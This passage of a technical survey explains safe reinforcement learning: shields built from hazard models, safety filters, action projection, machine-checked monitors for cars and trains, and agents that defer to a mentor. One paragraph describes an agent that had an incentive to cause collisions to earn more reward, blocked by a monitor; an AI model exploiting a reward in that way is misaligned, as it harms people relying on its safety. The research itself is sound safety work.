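- small changes in the parameters change the policy smoothly;
- the agent can generate two responses with the same random numbers;
- near a boundary, some change of parameters always improves all the nearly violated scores at once.

Like any limit on expected cost, the constraint applies to an average, which here is taken over prompts and responses. A policy that meets it may therefore still occasionally give a very harmful response.

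In a small artificial environment with three constraints, ZO-LBPG had no violations in ten runs at either of two noise levels. A primal-dual method earned more reward, but about two-thirds of its policies broke a constraint. The other test used a language model with three billion parameters, but the algorithm adjusted only an add-on with eight parameters. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 with no estimated violations. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 44 per cent of its policies fell below the threshold. Other models supplied the scores used to simulate judgements, so neither test involved human raters.

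These results are good evidence that the barrier and cautious steps help, but they do not test the theorem's constants. The theorem's formula gives an error allowance of more than 40 for each margin with the 2,048 trajectories per update used in the less noisy artificial test. The smallest margin at the start was 0.26, so an agent that subtracted the full allowance could not have certified even its starting policy. The amount of feedback needed is also a practical obstacle, because halving the permitted loss of helpfulness in the paper's bound requires 128 to 256 times as many human judgements, ignoring logarithmic factors.

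## How can a model given in advance be used to block unsafe actions?

Engineers who already have a model of the hazards can use it to build a shield, which blocks any action that would leave the agent with no way to stay safe. The model can omit the rewards, and sometimes the probabilities of different outcomes, so the agent still has much to learn.

### From a safety rule to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* illustrates the construction with a hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and has to learn how to save energy, because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, with X for "at the next step" and one step per second, the rule includes

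$$\mathrm{G}(0 < \text{level} < 100) \ \land \ \mathrm{G}\left((\text{open} \land \mathrm{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathrm{XX}\,\text{closed} \land \mathrm{XXX}\,\text{closed})\right)$$

and a matching condition for opening the valve.

The engineers also supply an abstract model, a simplified description of everything the tank might do. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The model doesn't include the probability of each flow.

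A program combines the rule and the model into a game. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The agent sets the valve, and an opponent picks any flow the model permits. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The program finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can keep following the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in this region.

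The main limits for the tank are easy to check by hand. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. Once the valve is closed, the tank could lose 3 litres before the agent may open it again, so when the level is low the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres.

If the real environment fits the model, every run provably satisfies the rule, however badly the agent has learned. The shield also provably blocks no more than necessary. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

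### A drone next to a building

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a drone flying among buildings in a south-west wind to explain the search for the winning region. In a smaller version of this example, the drone can fly one cell north or one cell east, but a gust may push it diagonally north-east instead. A building fills the bottom three cells of column 4. Row D is above the roof, and once the drone reaches that row it is permanently safe. The table shows which moves the shield allows.

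| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| C | North, east | North, east | North | Building |
| B | North, east | North | None | Building |
| A | North | None | None | Building |

The program works backwards from the crashes.

1. It lists the building's cells, 4A, 4B and 4C, as dangerous.
2. It adds 3A and 3B. From 3B, a gust can turn a move north into a crash at 4C, and a move east always hits the building. The same reasoning applies to 3A. Cell 3C stays off the list because a move north clears the roof with or without a gust.
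3. It adds 2A, because a move north may end in 3B and a move east must end in 3A or 3B.
4. It stops, because every other cell has a move that cannot end in a listed cell.

A drone in 2A can't crash on its next move, because there is an empty cell between it and the building. But whichever moves it chooses, the wind can later force it into the building. The shield therefore has to act earlier, by forbidding the move east from 1A. The time this search takes grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

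### Shields that allow some risk

An absolute shield ignores how likely an event is, so it treats a rare gust of wind the same as a certain one. If any sensor might fail at any moment, the shield may have to block every action. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the agent could afterwards keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next $h$ steps to at most $\varepsilon$.

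Suppose gusts occur on 5 per cent of moves and $\varepsilon = 0.03$. From 3B, the best move is north, with a 5 per cent chance of a crash. From 2A, a drone flying north reaches 3B only if there is a gust, so its risk is $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ and the shield allows the move. Flying east from 2A has a risk of about 0.095, so the shield still blocks it.

The threshold limits the risk of each action on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Like other limits on single actions, it does not limit the risk of a whole run. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the agent chooses at each of four steps between a harmless action and one with a 10 per cent risk. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shield allows the risky action every time, and an agent that always takes it fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 per cent.

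A shield could keep a record and allow the risky action only once. Könighofer and colleagues object that such schemes tend to be overcautious and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of past risks that did no harm.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk without sometimes blocking a policy that already respects it. Suppose the wind blows a drone left or right with equal probability, and on each side the drone can take a harmless route or a fatal one. If the limit on total risk is 50 per cent, a policy that takes the fatal route on only one side meets it exactly, but a policy that takes it on both sides always crashes. When the drone is on one side, the shield has no record of what the policy would have done on the other. It can't guarantee the limit if it allows the fatal route on both sides, but blocking that route on either side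 interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore propose several compromises. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the policy would make the riskiest choices in situations that did not arise. It guarantees that risk stays within the limit, but in their tests it allowed only the actions that an absolute shield would. An "optimistic" shield assumes the safest choices in those situations, so it blocks little and has a weaker guarantee. A third type starts strict and allows more actions after particular histories, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It was safe and much more permissive, though it can need a very large set of histories.

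### Replacing, projecting and masking

A shield can change the agent's behaviour in several ways. Suppose an action is a motor setting between −1 and 1, only settings between −0.4 and 0.4 are safe, and the agent proposes 0.9.

- *Replacement* substitutes some safe action, such as a random one or the output of a backup controller.
- *Projection* picks the nearest safe action, 0.4.
- *Masking* lets the agent choose only among safe actions. With a finite list of actions, the shield deletes the unsafe ones. With a continuous range, it can shrink the whole range to fit, which turns 0.9 into 0.36 and also turns a harmless 0.3 into 0.12.

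Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. They used five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each configuration, with 60,000 training steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor. None of the three methods violated safety. The unshielded agents did in both tasks, even after their learning had levelled off.

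On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Projection needed a backup because small numerical errors sometimes kept the program from finding any safe action. This ranking is tentative because both tasks are simple and the masking method for continuous actions works only when the safe range has a convenient shape.

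### What blocking does to learning

A shield can speed up learning by preventing disasters that don't help the agent learn. In one simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver packages while avoiding a second drone. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent.

In another simulation, wind displaced the drone on 5 per cent of moves, and the shield had a 20-step lookahead. Agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than an agent without a shield. With a threshold of zero, the agent had to fly all the way around the buildings and earned less reward. Shields can also slow learning, because an agent that never encounters an unsafe state may generalise less well.

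When the shield overrides the agent, the designer must choose which action the agent learns from. If the agent credits the reward to its own unsafe proposal, it may keep proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always corrects them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* therefore requires the shield to stay in place after training. Krasowski and colleagues got the best results by crediting the proposed action and subtracting a penalty for each intervention. With this penalty, both replacement and projection led to higher reward on the quadrotor task than the average unshielded agent received.

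Learning from the executed action instead of the one the agent chose can work badly with algorithms designed to learn only from their own choices. In the final pendulum tests, most combinations of methods had an average reward between −0.06 and −0.15, where zero is perfect. Two versions of one such algorithm, PPO, scored −1.14 and −0.52 when they used projection and learned from the executed actions. The shield was still changing 76 and 28 per cent of their actions, respectively.

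### When a filter costs no performance

Many researchers have assumed that overriding an agent's actions must limit how well it can eventually perform. In 2026, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that this need not happen. They use the term "safety filter" for a component that works like a shield but applies directly to the original, often continuous, states instead of a finite abstraction. Their main conditions are:

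- The filter is perfect, which means that it changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever.
- Every training episode starts in that region.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The same filter stays in place after training.

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. To the agent, the filter is part of the environment, which is still an MDP, so any learning algorithm that converges on all such MDPs also converges with the filter in place. The best return with the filter equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least as high because the filter doesn't change a policy that never risks leaving the safe region, and it is no higher because the filter makes every policy safe. So if learning comes within $\varepsilon$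 of the best filtered return, the filtered policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

The theorem compares the agent only with policies that never fail, so a policy that risks failure might earn more reward. The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes. If the filter is overcautious, the agent can match only the best policy the filter permits, as with the drone that had to go around the buildings.

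Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings. Exact methods for computing a perfect filter don't scale beyond six continuous state variables, so they trained neural networks to approximate one. A filter that relied on a network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. Another filter simulated each proposed action followed by a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as standing still. It had no violations in two tasks with five random seeds each, and the agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. If the filter's simulation is accurate, a poor backup policy makes this filter stricter but not less safe.

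### Different proposals, same action

The theorem assumes a learning algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment. Projection can make that policy harder to find. If the safe range ends at 0.4, proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 both become 0.4 and have the same consequences. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

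Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating how a small change in the action would affect the return. Suppose the best setting is 0.2 and the agent proposes 0.9. Changing the proposal to 0.88 or 0.92 doesn't change the return, so the agent gets no signal that a lower setting would be better. If an action has several components, the agent loses only the information about moving directly towards or away from the edge of the safe set.

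The effect of the projection depends on where the designers put it. If they treat it as part of the environment, the agent has to learn its effects from data, and errors in the agent's value estimates may happen to produce a useful gradient. If they build it into the policy and differentiate through it, the gradient towards the safe set is exactly zero. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable return is the same either way, but the agent may not reach it.

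They tested both designs on four tasks. With TD3, which learns deterministic policies, treating the projection as part of the environment worked clearly better on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum task. With A2C, which learns stochastic policies, the two designs are mathematically equivalent and gave the same results.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 1, proposing 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.25 and proposing 0.5 gives a penalty of only 0.01, so the agent again has a reason to move towards the safe range. With suitable penalties, building the projection into the policy matched or beat the alternative for TD3, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The weight has to be chosen carefully, because large penalties in the environment's reward sharply reduced performance on the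 pendulum.

### Scale and cost

According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can compute shields for models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Five variables with 100 possible values each give 10 billion combinations. Engineers can shrink the model by removing whatever is irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination.

The shield also needs the current state as input. It can keep the drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the camera software recognises an obstacle. Researchers have built shields for agents that observe only part of the state, but these shields have to be more cautious. Könighofer and colleagues report that work on shielded reinforcement learning began with computer games in 2018 and has only recently reached robotics and autonomous driving.

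Some groups derive the safety check with a theorem prover instead of solving a game. Others learn the model from data, so its error bounds may be wrong.

### Behaviour missing from the model

Suppose the water tank's inflow can reach 3 litres per second, but the model's maximum is 2. At 93 litres, the shield lets the agent open the valve. Three seconds later the tank may have received 9 litres and overflowed, even though the agent took only actions the shield allowed.

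The shield may stop blocking unsafe actions once an observation contradicts the model. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the construction for the tank counts any such observation as a win for the agent. The game then enters a "paradise state" where the agent can no longer lose, and the shield allows every action. Engineers who want protection in this situation have to add it separately, for example by making a drone land as soon as its movements contradict the model.

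Absolute and probabilistic shields are vulnerable to different errors in the model. The absolute shield for the drone depends only on which moves are possible, so it still works if gusts are more common than expected. The probabilistic shield also depends on how often gusts occur. If they occur on 20 per cent of moves instead of 5, the risk of flying north from 2A is 4 per cent, which is 16 times the calculated figure and above the 3 per cent threshold. Both shields fail if a gust can also blow the drone due east, since a drone flying north from 3C could then hit the building.

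Engineers can protect against omissions by including more behaviours in the model, but this makes the shield stricter. If the tank's inflow may reach 3 litres per second, the shield must forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 90 litres, instead of 93. If the valve may also stick open permanently, the tank could overflow from any starting level, so the winning region is empty. No absolute shield exists in that case unless the engineers relax the rule or change the tank, for instance by adding a second valve.

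## What does a machine-checked proof add?

The water tank's shield came from a search through 602 states. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a search program must first divide them into cells, which makes it either less precise or very slow. A theorem prover avoids this by working directly with the equations of motion. One proof can cover every speed and distance, every moment between two control decisions, and any number of decisions.

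### Differential dynamic logic

A hybrid system combines a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. Differential dynamic logic, which the computer scientist André Platzer introduced in 2008, is a language for stating and proving facts about such systems. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, accepts a claim only if it follows from a fixed set of axioms by fixed rules. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) report in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that researchers have used similar methods to check aircraft collision avoidance, European train control and quadcopters.

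The safety claims in this section mostly have the form

$$\text{init} \rightarrow [\{\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant}\}^*]\ \text{safe}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- "init" is a condition on the starting state, and the arrow means "if … then".
- "ctrl" is a small program that lists every choice the controller may make.
- The semicolon means "followed by".
- "plant" contains the differential equations for the motion that follows each choice.
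- The star means any number of repetitions, including none.
- The square brackets mean "after every possible run of the program inside".
- "safe" is the condition that must hold.

The claim is therefore that a system starting in "init" is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion, whichever of the listed choices the controller makes. The claim involves no probabilities, so it is a hard guarantee as Krasowski and colleagues use the term.

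The prover cannot work through infinitely many rounds one at a time. It needs a *loop invariant*, a condition $J$ that satisfies three requirements:

1. $J$ holds at the start: $\text{init} \rightarrow J$.
2. One round preserves it: $J \rightarrow [\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant}]\,J$.
3. It implies safety: $J \rightarrow \text{safe}$.

By induction, $J$ then holds after every round. $J$ serves the same purpose as a shield's winning region, but it is a formula rather than a list of states.

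### A car approaching a stop sign

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues illustrate the logic with a car at position $x$ that must not pass a stop sign at $m$. The car has speed $v$, brakes at rate $B$ or accelerates at rate $A$, and makes a new decision at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. The parts of the claim are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{init:}\quad & v^2 \leq 2B(m-x),\ v \geq 0,\ A \geq 0,\ B > 0\\
\text{ctrl:}\quad & (a := -B)\ \cup\ (?G;\ a := A)\\
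\text{plant:}\quad & t := 0;\ \{x' = v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \&\ v \geq 0,\ t \leq \varepsilon\}\\
\text{safe:}\quad & x \leq m
\end{aligned}$$

The sign $\cup$ means a free choice between two options. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it passes the test $?G$. In the plant, $x' = v$ means that position changes at rate $v$. The conditions after the "&" limit how long the motion can last before the next decision and prevent the car from reversing.

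The test $G$ has to ensure that the car can still stop if it accelerates until the next decision. In $\varepsilon$ seconds it travels $v\varepsilon + A\varepsilon^2/2$ and reaches a speed of $v + A\varepsilon$. Stopping from there takes another $(v+A\varepsilon)^2/(2B)$. The distance to the sign must therefore satisfy

$$m - x \ \geq\ v\varepsilon + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2B}.$$

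Multiplying by $2B$ and collecting terms gives the test in the proved model:

$$2B(m-x) \ \geq\ v^2 + (A+B)(A\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon v).$$

Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s, with $B = 5$ m/s², $A = 2$ m/s² and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ s. Full braking from this speed takes $100/10 = 10$ m. The right-hand side of the test is $100 + 7 \times 2.02 = 114.14$, so the car may accelerate only if it has at least 11.414 m left. It would cover 1.01 m of this while accelerating to 10.2 m/s, and the other 10.404 m while braking. With 11 m left, it can still stop but must brake immediately because the test fails.

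A suitable loop invariant is $v^2 \leq 2B(m-x)$, which means that the car has room to stop. The starting condition includes it. Braking preserves it because $v^2$ and $2B(m-x)$ both fall at the rate $2Bv$. Accelerating preserves it because the test allows for the longest possible interval, and so covers shorter ones too. Since $v^2$ is never negative, the invariant implies $x \leq m$.

This proof is short enough to check by hand, but those for aircraft and trains are much longer. The prover rejects any proof with a gap or an algebra mistake. It also keeps $A$, $B$ and $\varepsilon$ as symbols, so engineers who fit different brakes can put in the new value without redoing the proof.

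### From the proof to a runtime check

The proof shows that certain actions are safe but not which of them is best. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, leave that choice to a learning agent. Their method, justified speculative control (JSC), uses two checks that KeYmaera X can derive from the model, each with a proof of correctness.

The *controller monitor* checks a proposed action before the agent takes it. For the car, it allows braking at any time and acceleration only if the test holds. The *model monitor* compares the last observed change with the equations of motion. If the car accelerated for 0.1 s from 10 m/s, its speed should now be 10.2 m/s and it should have moved 1.01 m. Real measurements would almost never match these values exactly, so a practical model has to allow for some error.

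As long as the observations fit the model, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the agent reaches is safe, during and after learning, whatever learning algorithm it uses. If an observation contradicts the model, JSC lets the agent take any action, just as the water tank's shield does when its model fails. The reasoning is that a false model no longer justifies forbidding anything. From then on, there is no safety guarantee.

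The alarm may also come too late. Suppose the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, and it accelerates with exactly 11.414 m to go. Its speed rises to 10.2 m/s as predicted, so the model monitor detects nothing. The fault appears only when the car brakes, and by then it needs 13 m to stop but has 10.4 m.

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy once from each of 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. With JSC, no run ended in a crash, compared with 10,492 for the same learning algorithm without the checks. But the JSC agent fell too far behind in 12,375 runs and kept a steady distance in only 473. The agent without the checks kept a steady distance in 72.

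In another test, the simulator moved the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5 per cent, a disturbance the model did not include. The theorem no longer applied, but the JSC policy crashed from only 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for the unrestricted policy. A variant rewarded the agent for returning to behaviour that fitted the model. With disturbances at 50 per cent, it reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. Fulton and Platzer describe these experiments as preliminary.

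### Several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a finite set of candidate models, each with its own proof. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate and discards a candidate when an observation contradicts it.

Suppose the designers do not know whether the car brakes at 4 or 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car may at first accelerate only if it is at least 14.015 m from the sign, the distance required for the weaker brakes. If braking for 0.1 s well before the sign slows the car by 0.5 m/s instead of 0.4, the algorithm can discard the weaker model and use the 11.414 m limit from then on. A more active version of the algorithm looks for safe experiments of this kind. If such an experiment is available in every state for every wrong model, the probability that any given wrong model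 remains tends to zero.

Designers can build the set using what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates. Each update changes the equations, the controller and the proof together. For example, one update adds a disturbance to the motion and widens the controller's safety distances to match, and another turns a stationary obstacle into a moving one.

A cruise-control simulation multiplied the car's acceleration by an unknown factor, redrawn for each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no safety violations, while JSC crashed 204 times and earned a lower total reward.

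The safety theorem requires the initial set to contain the true model. If the set doesn't contain it, the agent may eventually discard every candidate. Every action is then trivially "safe under all remaining models", so the basic algorithm allows any action, as JSC does.

### Learning from camera images

These methods assume that the agent knows the positions and speeds in its formulas, but a car with a camera first has to find the stop sign in an image. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) adds an object detector that estimates the positions of everything relevant to safety. The controller monitor uses these estimates, and if it rejects an action, the system substitutes a random safe one.

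The policy learns from the whole image, so the detector does not need to recognise objects that matter only for reward. Hunt and colleagues trained each detector on synthetic pictures made by pasting one image of each object onto a background in different positions and rotations.

The safety theorem assumes that every estimated position is within a known distance of the true one. The guard subtracts this distance from the measured gap. If the stop sign could be half a metre closer than it appears, the car in the example needs a measured gap of 11.914 m before it may accelerate. The theorem also assumes that the models of the motion and the controller are correct and that a safe action is always available.

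Hunt and colleagues compared the method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in four simple visual environments. PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions in each environment during training, and the new method took none. The new method's final reward was almost the same as PPO's in three environments and much higher in the fourth, cruise control (967 against 529).

In one environment, the agent earned reward for clearing up messes. Hitting an obstacle created more messes to clear, so the agent had an incentive to be unsafe. The monitor prevented this exploit because its safety rule does not depend on the reward.

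The limit on detector error is hard to justify outside such simple environments because it has to hold for every image the agent will see. If the detector misses an object altogether, there is no estimated position, so allowing for error in the estimate doesn't help. Hunt and colleagues still call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. Fulton and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the image method, acknowledge in their paper on end-to-end learning that it is difficult even to define a correct vision system.

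### Updating the proof during learning

A guard that designers fix in advance can be more cautious than necessary. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, which improves its guard as the agent learns. REVEL uses *abstract interpretation* instead of KeYmaera X. This technique calculates a set, such as a box of positions and speeds, that is certain to contain every reachable state and may contain others. If the set includes no unsafe state, the policy is safe in the model.

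Checking a neural network in this way during training would take too long. The best available tools failed to verify a single network from the REVEL experiments within half an hour. REVEL therefore combines an unverified network $f$ with a simple verified controller $g$ and an invariant $\phi$:

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if every possible next state is in } \phi\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

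The combined policy is safe however badly the network behaves. Learning repeats three steps.

1. The network learns to imitate the verified controller.
2. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the network, while $g$ and $\phi$ stay the same.
3. The program looks for a new controller that behaves more like the improved policy and verifies it, which also gives a new invariant.

In the third step, the program divides the state space into regions and fits a linear rule in each, using only rules it can prove safe.

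Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks. It performed better than a version with a fixed guard on four of them, two by a wide margin. Two learning methods without verification each violated safety in eight tasks. One of them, Constrained Policy Optimization, averaged 9,906 violations per run on the pendulum.

Verification was slow. In eight of the tasks, updating the guard took 87 per cent of the training time on average. In the slowest task, it took almost eight hours, compared with 72 minutes for the network.

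Designers also had to supply a safe first controller and a worst-case model for each task. REVEL never revises this model, so the new guards can make better use of the designers' initial knowledge but cannot correct it.

### Proofs with adjustable limits

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the guard change with new data without repeating the proof. The unknown quantities and the limits on them stay in the proof as symbols. The agent fills in the limits as it learns, and narrower limits allow more actions.

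One of their examples is a train on a track whose slope is unknown. At position $x$, the slope adds $f(x)$ to the train's acceleration. Engineers must supply an overall maximum for $f$ and a constant $k$, the most that $f$ can change per metre. Suppose the train measured $\omega_i$ at an earlier position $x_i$, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ (here $\varepsilon$ is a failure probability, not a reaction time),

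$$f(x) \leq \omega_i + k|x - x_i| + \sigma z_\varepsilon,$$

where $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. For a probability of 1 in 10 million, $z_\varepsilon$ is about 5.2. If $\sigma = 0.1$ m/s², the noise allowance is 0.52 m/s², a tenth of the braking rate in the car example. Averaging 25 independent measurements reduces it to about 0.10. But some of these come from farther away, which increases the term with $k$.

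The agent learns how to make this trade-off and when to use its "safety budget", the total failure probability that the designers allow. It must choose which measurements to combine without seeing their values, or it could keep only the ones that make the track look safest. It also must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of any violation in the whole run is at most the budget. When the budget runs out, the agent stops using new measurements to narrow its limits, but the guarantee still holds.

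The table compares the adaptive guard with a fixed one and with no guard, averaged over three random seeds.

| Task | Return, no guard | Return, fixed guard | Return, adaptive guard | Training crashes, no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train, regular tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
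| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither guard allowed any crashes. The adaptive guard recovered most of the return lost with the fixed guard and added less than 15 per cent to training time. In the bridge task, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

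The results are strong evidence that adapting the guard improves performance. They are weaker evidence for the failure probability, which was 1 in 10 million per episode in all but the first task, because no feasible number of simulated episodes could confirm a probability that small. The figure also depends on the noise model and would be invalid if a sensor occasionally gave a wildly wrong reading.

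The four case studies required 32 proofs about the models. KeYmaera X completed 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour. Writing the models still takes expertise.

### What the prover checks and what people trust

KeYmaera X checks that the safety claim follows from the model, but not that the model matches the car. The table shows how various errors would affect the car in the braking example. In the first four rows, the car accelerates when its measured distance to the sign is exactly 11.414 m, then brakes fully at the next decision.

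| Trusted part | Example of an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | The road slopes down by 5 per cent | Passes the sign by 1.2 m |
| Constants | The brakes deliver 4 m/s², not 5 | Passes it by 2.6 m |
| Timing | The next decision comes after 0.2 s, not 0.1 | Passes it by 1.4 m |
| Sensors | The measured distance is 1 m too long | Passes it by 1 m |
| Object detection | The software misses the sign | Does not brake for it |
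| Code | A programmer enters $2B(m-x) \geq v^2$ as the test | Can pass it by 1.4 m |

Users also have to trust the prover. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) puts the part of KeYmaera X that must be correct at under 2,000 lines of code. Proof search and the automatic search for invariants lie outside this core. A bug there may prevent a proof from succeeding, but the core still checks every step. *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (2021) explains that this design makes correctness easier to achieve because convenience features can be added without enlarging the critical code. The exception is real arithmetic, where KeYmaera X relies on procedures that do not produce checkable proofs, because those that do can handle only small problems.

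The prover also does not check whether a formula expresses the intended property. Hunt and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a moving point that must not hit an obstacle. In the printed formula, the obstacle is behind the point, which can only move forwards, so the claim is true whatever the controller does. We would learn nothing about avoiding collisions from its proof. The error is probably a misprint, and their experiments used other models that researchers had already verified.

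In these papers, the machine-checked proofs cover the claims about the models. The theorems that a guarded learning agent stays safe, including Feng and colleagues' limit on the failure probability, were proved and checked by hand. The final translation from formula to running program can also be manual. For their 2019 experiments, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python themselves, and they point out that a verified compiler could have removed this source of error.

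## Can an agent avoid disasters by asking for help?

Monitors and shields need a written model of the hazards. When nobody can write one, an agent can ask a mentor, a person or trusted policy that shows it what to do. An agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor, but it saves the mentor no work. Researchers have therefore looked for agents that provably ask less and less often and still avoid disaster, but it is difficult to decide when an agent should ask.

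### Taking only actions the mentor might take

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019), the agent starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and how the mentor behaves in it. The mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have a probability greater than some fixed $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is best in the long run. Otherwise the mentor can be quite bad at the task. For example, if no action is dangerous, a mentor that chooses at random qualifies.

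The agent works in intervals of a fixed length.

1. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If the mentor would never take this action under one of them, the agent delegates and the mentor acts instead.
3. It updates its probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

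The check relies on the mentor being cautious enough that no action it might take leads into a trap. The agent is therefore safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on its list. In the two-environment problem, suppose the agent draws environment A and wants to take $a$. The mentor would never take $a$ in environment B, so the agent delegates. The mentor takes $a$, which rules out B, and the agent never has to ask again.

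An agent that discards unlikely hypotheses can act despite remote doubts, but it might discard the true hypothesis. If all hypotheses are equally likely at first, the chance of this is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 4 per cent for $N = 5$ hypotheses and a threshold of $\eta = 0.01$.

Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by measuring how much information the agent gains from them. The agent delegates only when hypotheses with a total probability of at least $\eta$ disagree with the others about what the mentor might do, so it learns from watching the mentor. Its initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, and each delegation reduces this on average by at least an amount proportional to $\eta\epsilon$. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$, however long the agent runs.

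With a suitable threshold, the regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most of order $N^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. This regret is relative to the best policy, so an agent that plans far enough ahead eventually outperforms a mediocre mentor. Suppose $\gamma = 0.999999$, so the agent plans about a million steps ahead. Then $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ is about 0.03, and the number of delegations scales with its inverse, about 32. With ten hypotheses, $N^{3/2}$ is also about 32, which raises the regret bound to 1, the worst possible value, even without the constants. With 100 hypotheses, the agent would have to plan more than a trillion steps ahead for the bound to fall below 1.

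### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for environments that may have infinitely many states. Their Bayesian agent, Mentee, has a prior over all computable environments and another over a set of possible mentor policies, which must include the mentor's actual policy. Mentee maximises expected reward under its current beliefs except when the mentor is exploring on its behalf.

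Its probability of deferring to the mentor at step $t$ depends on how much it expects to learn:

$$\beta_t = \sum_{m \geq 1} w_m \sum_{k < m,\ k \leq t} \min\left(1,\ \frac{c\,V_{m,k}}{m}\right), \quad \text{where } w_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}.$$

Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control, and $c$ is a constant that sets how readily Mentee defers. The weights $w_m$ keep the total from exceeding 1. The terms with $k > 0$ maintain the chance of deferring after a stretch of mentoring has begun, since some things take many steps to learn.

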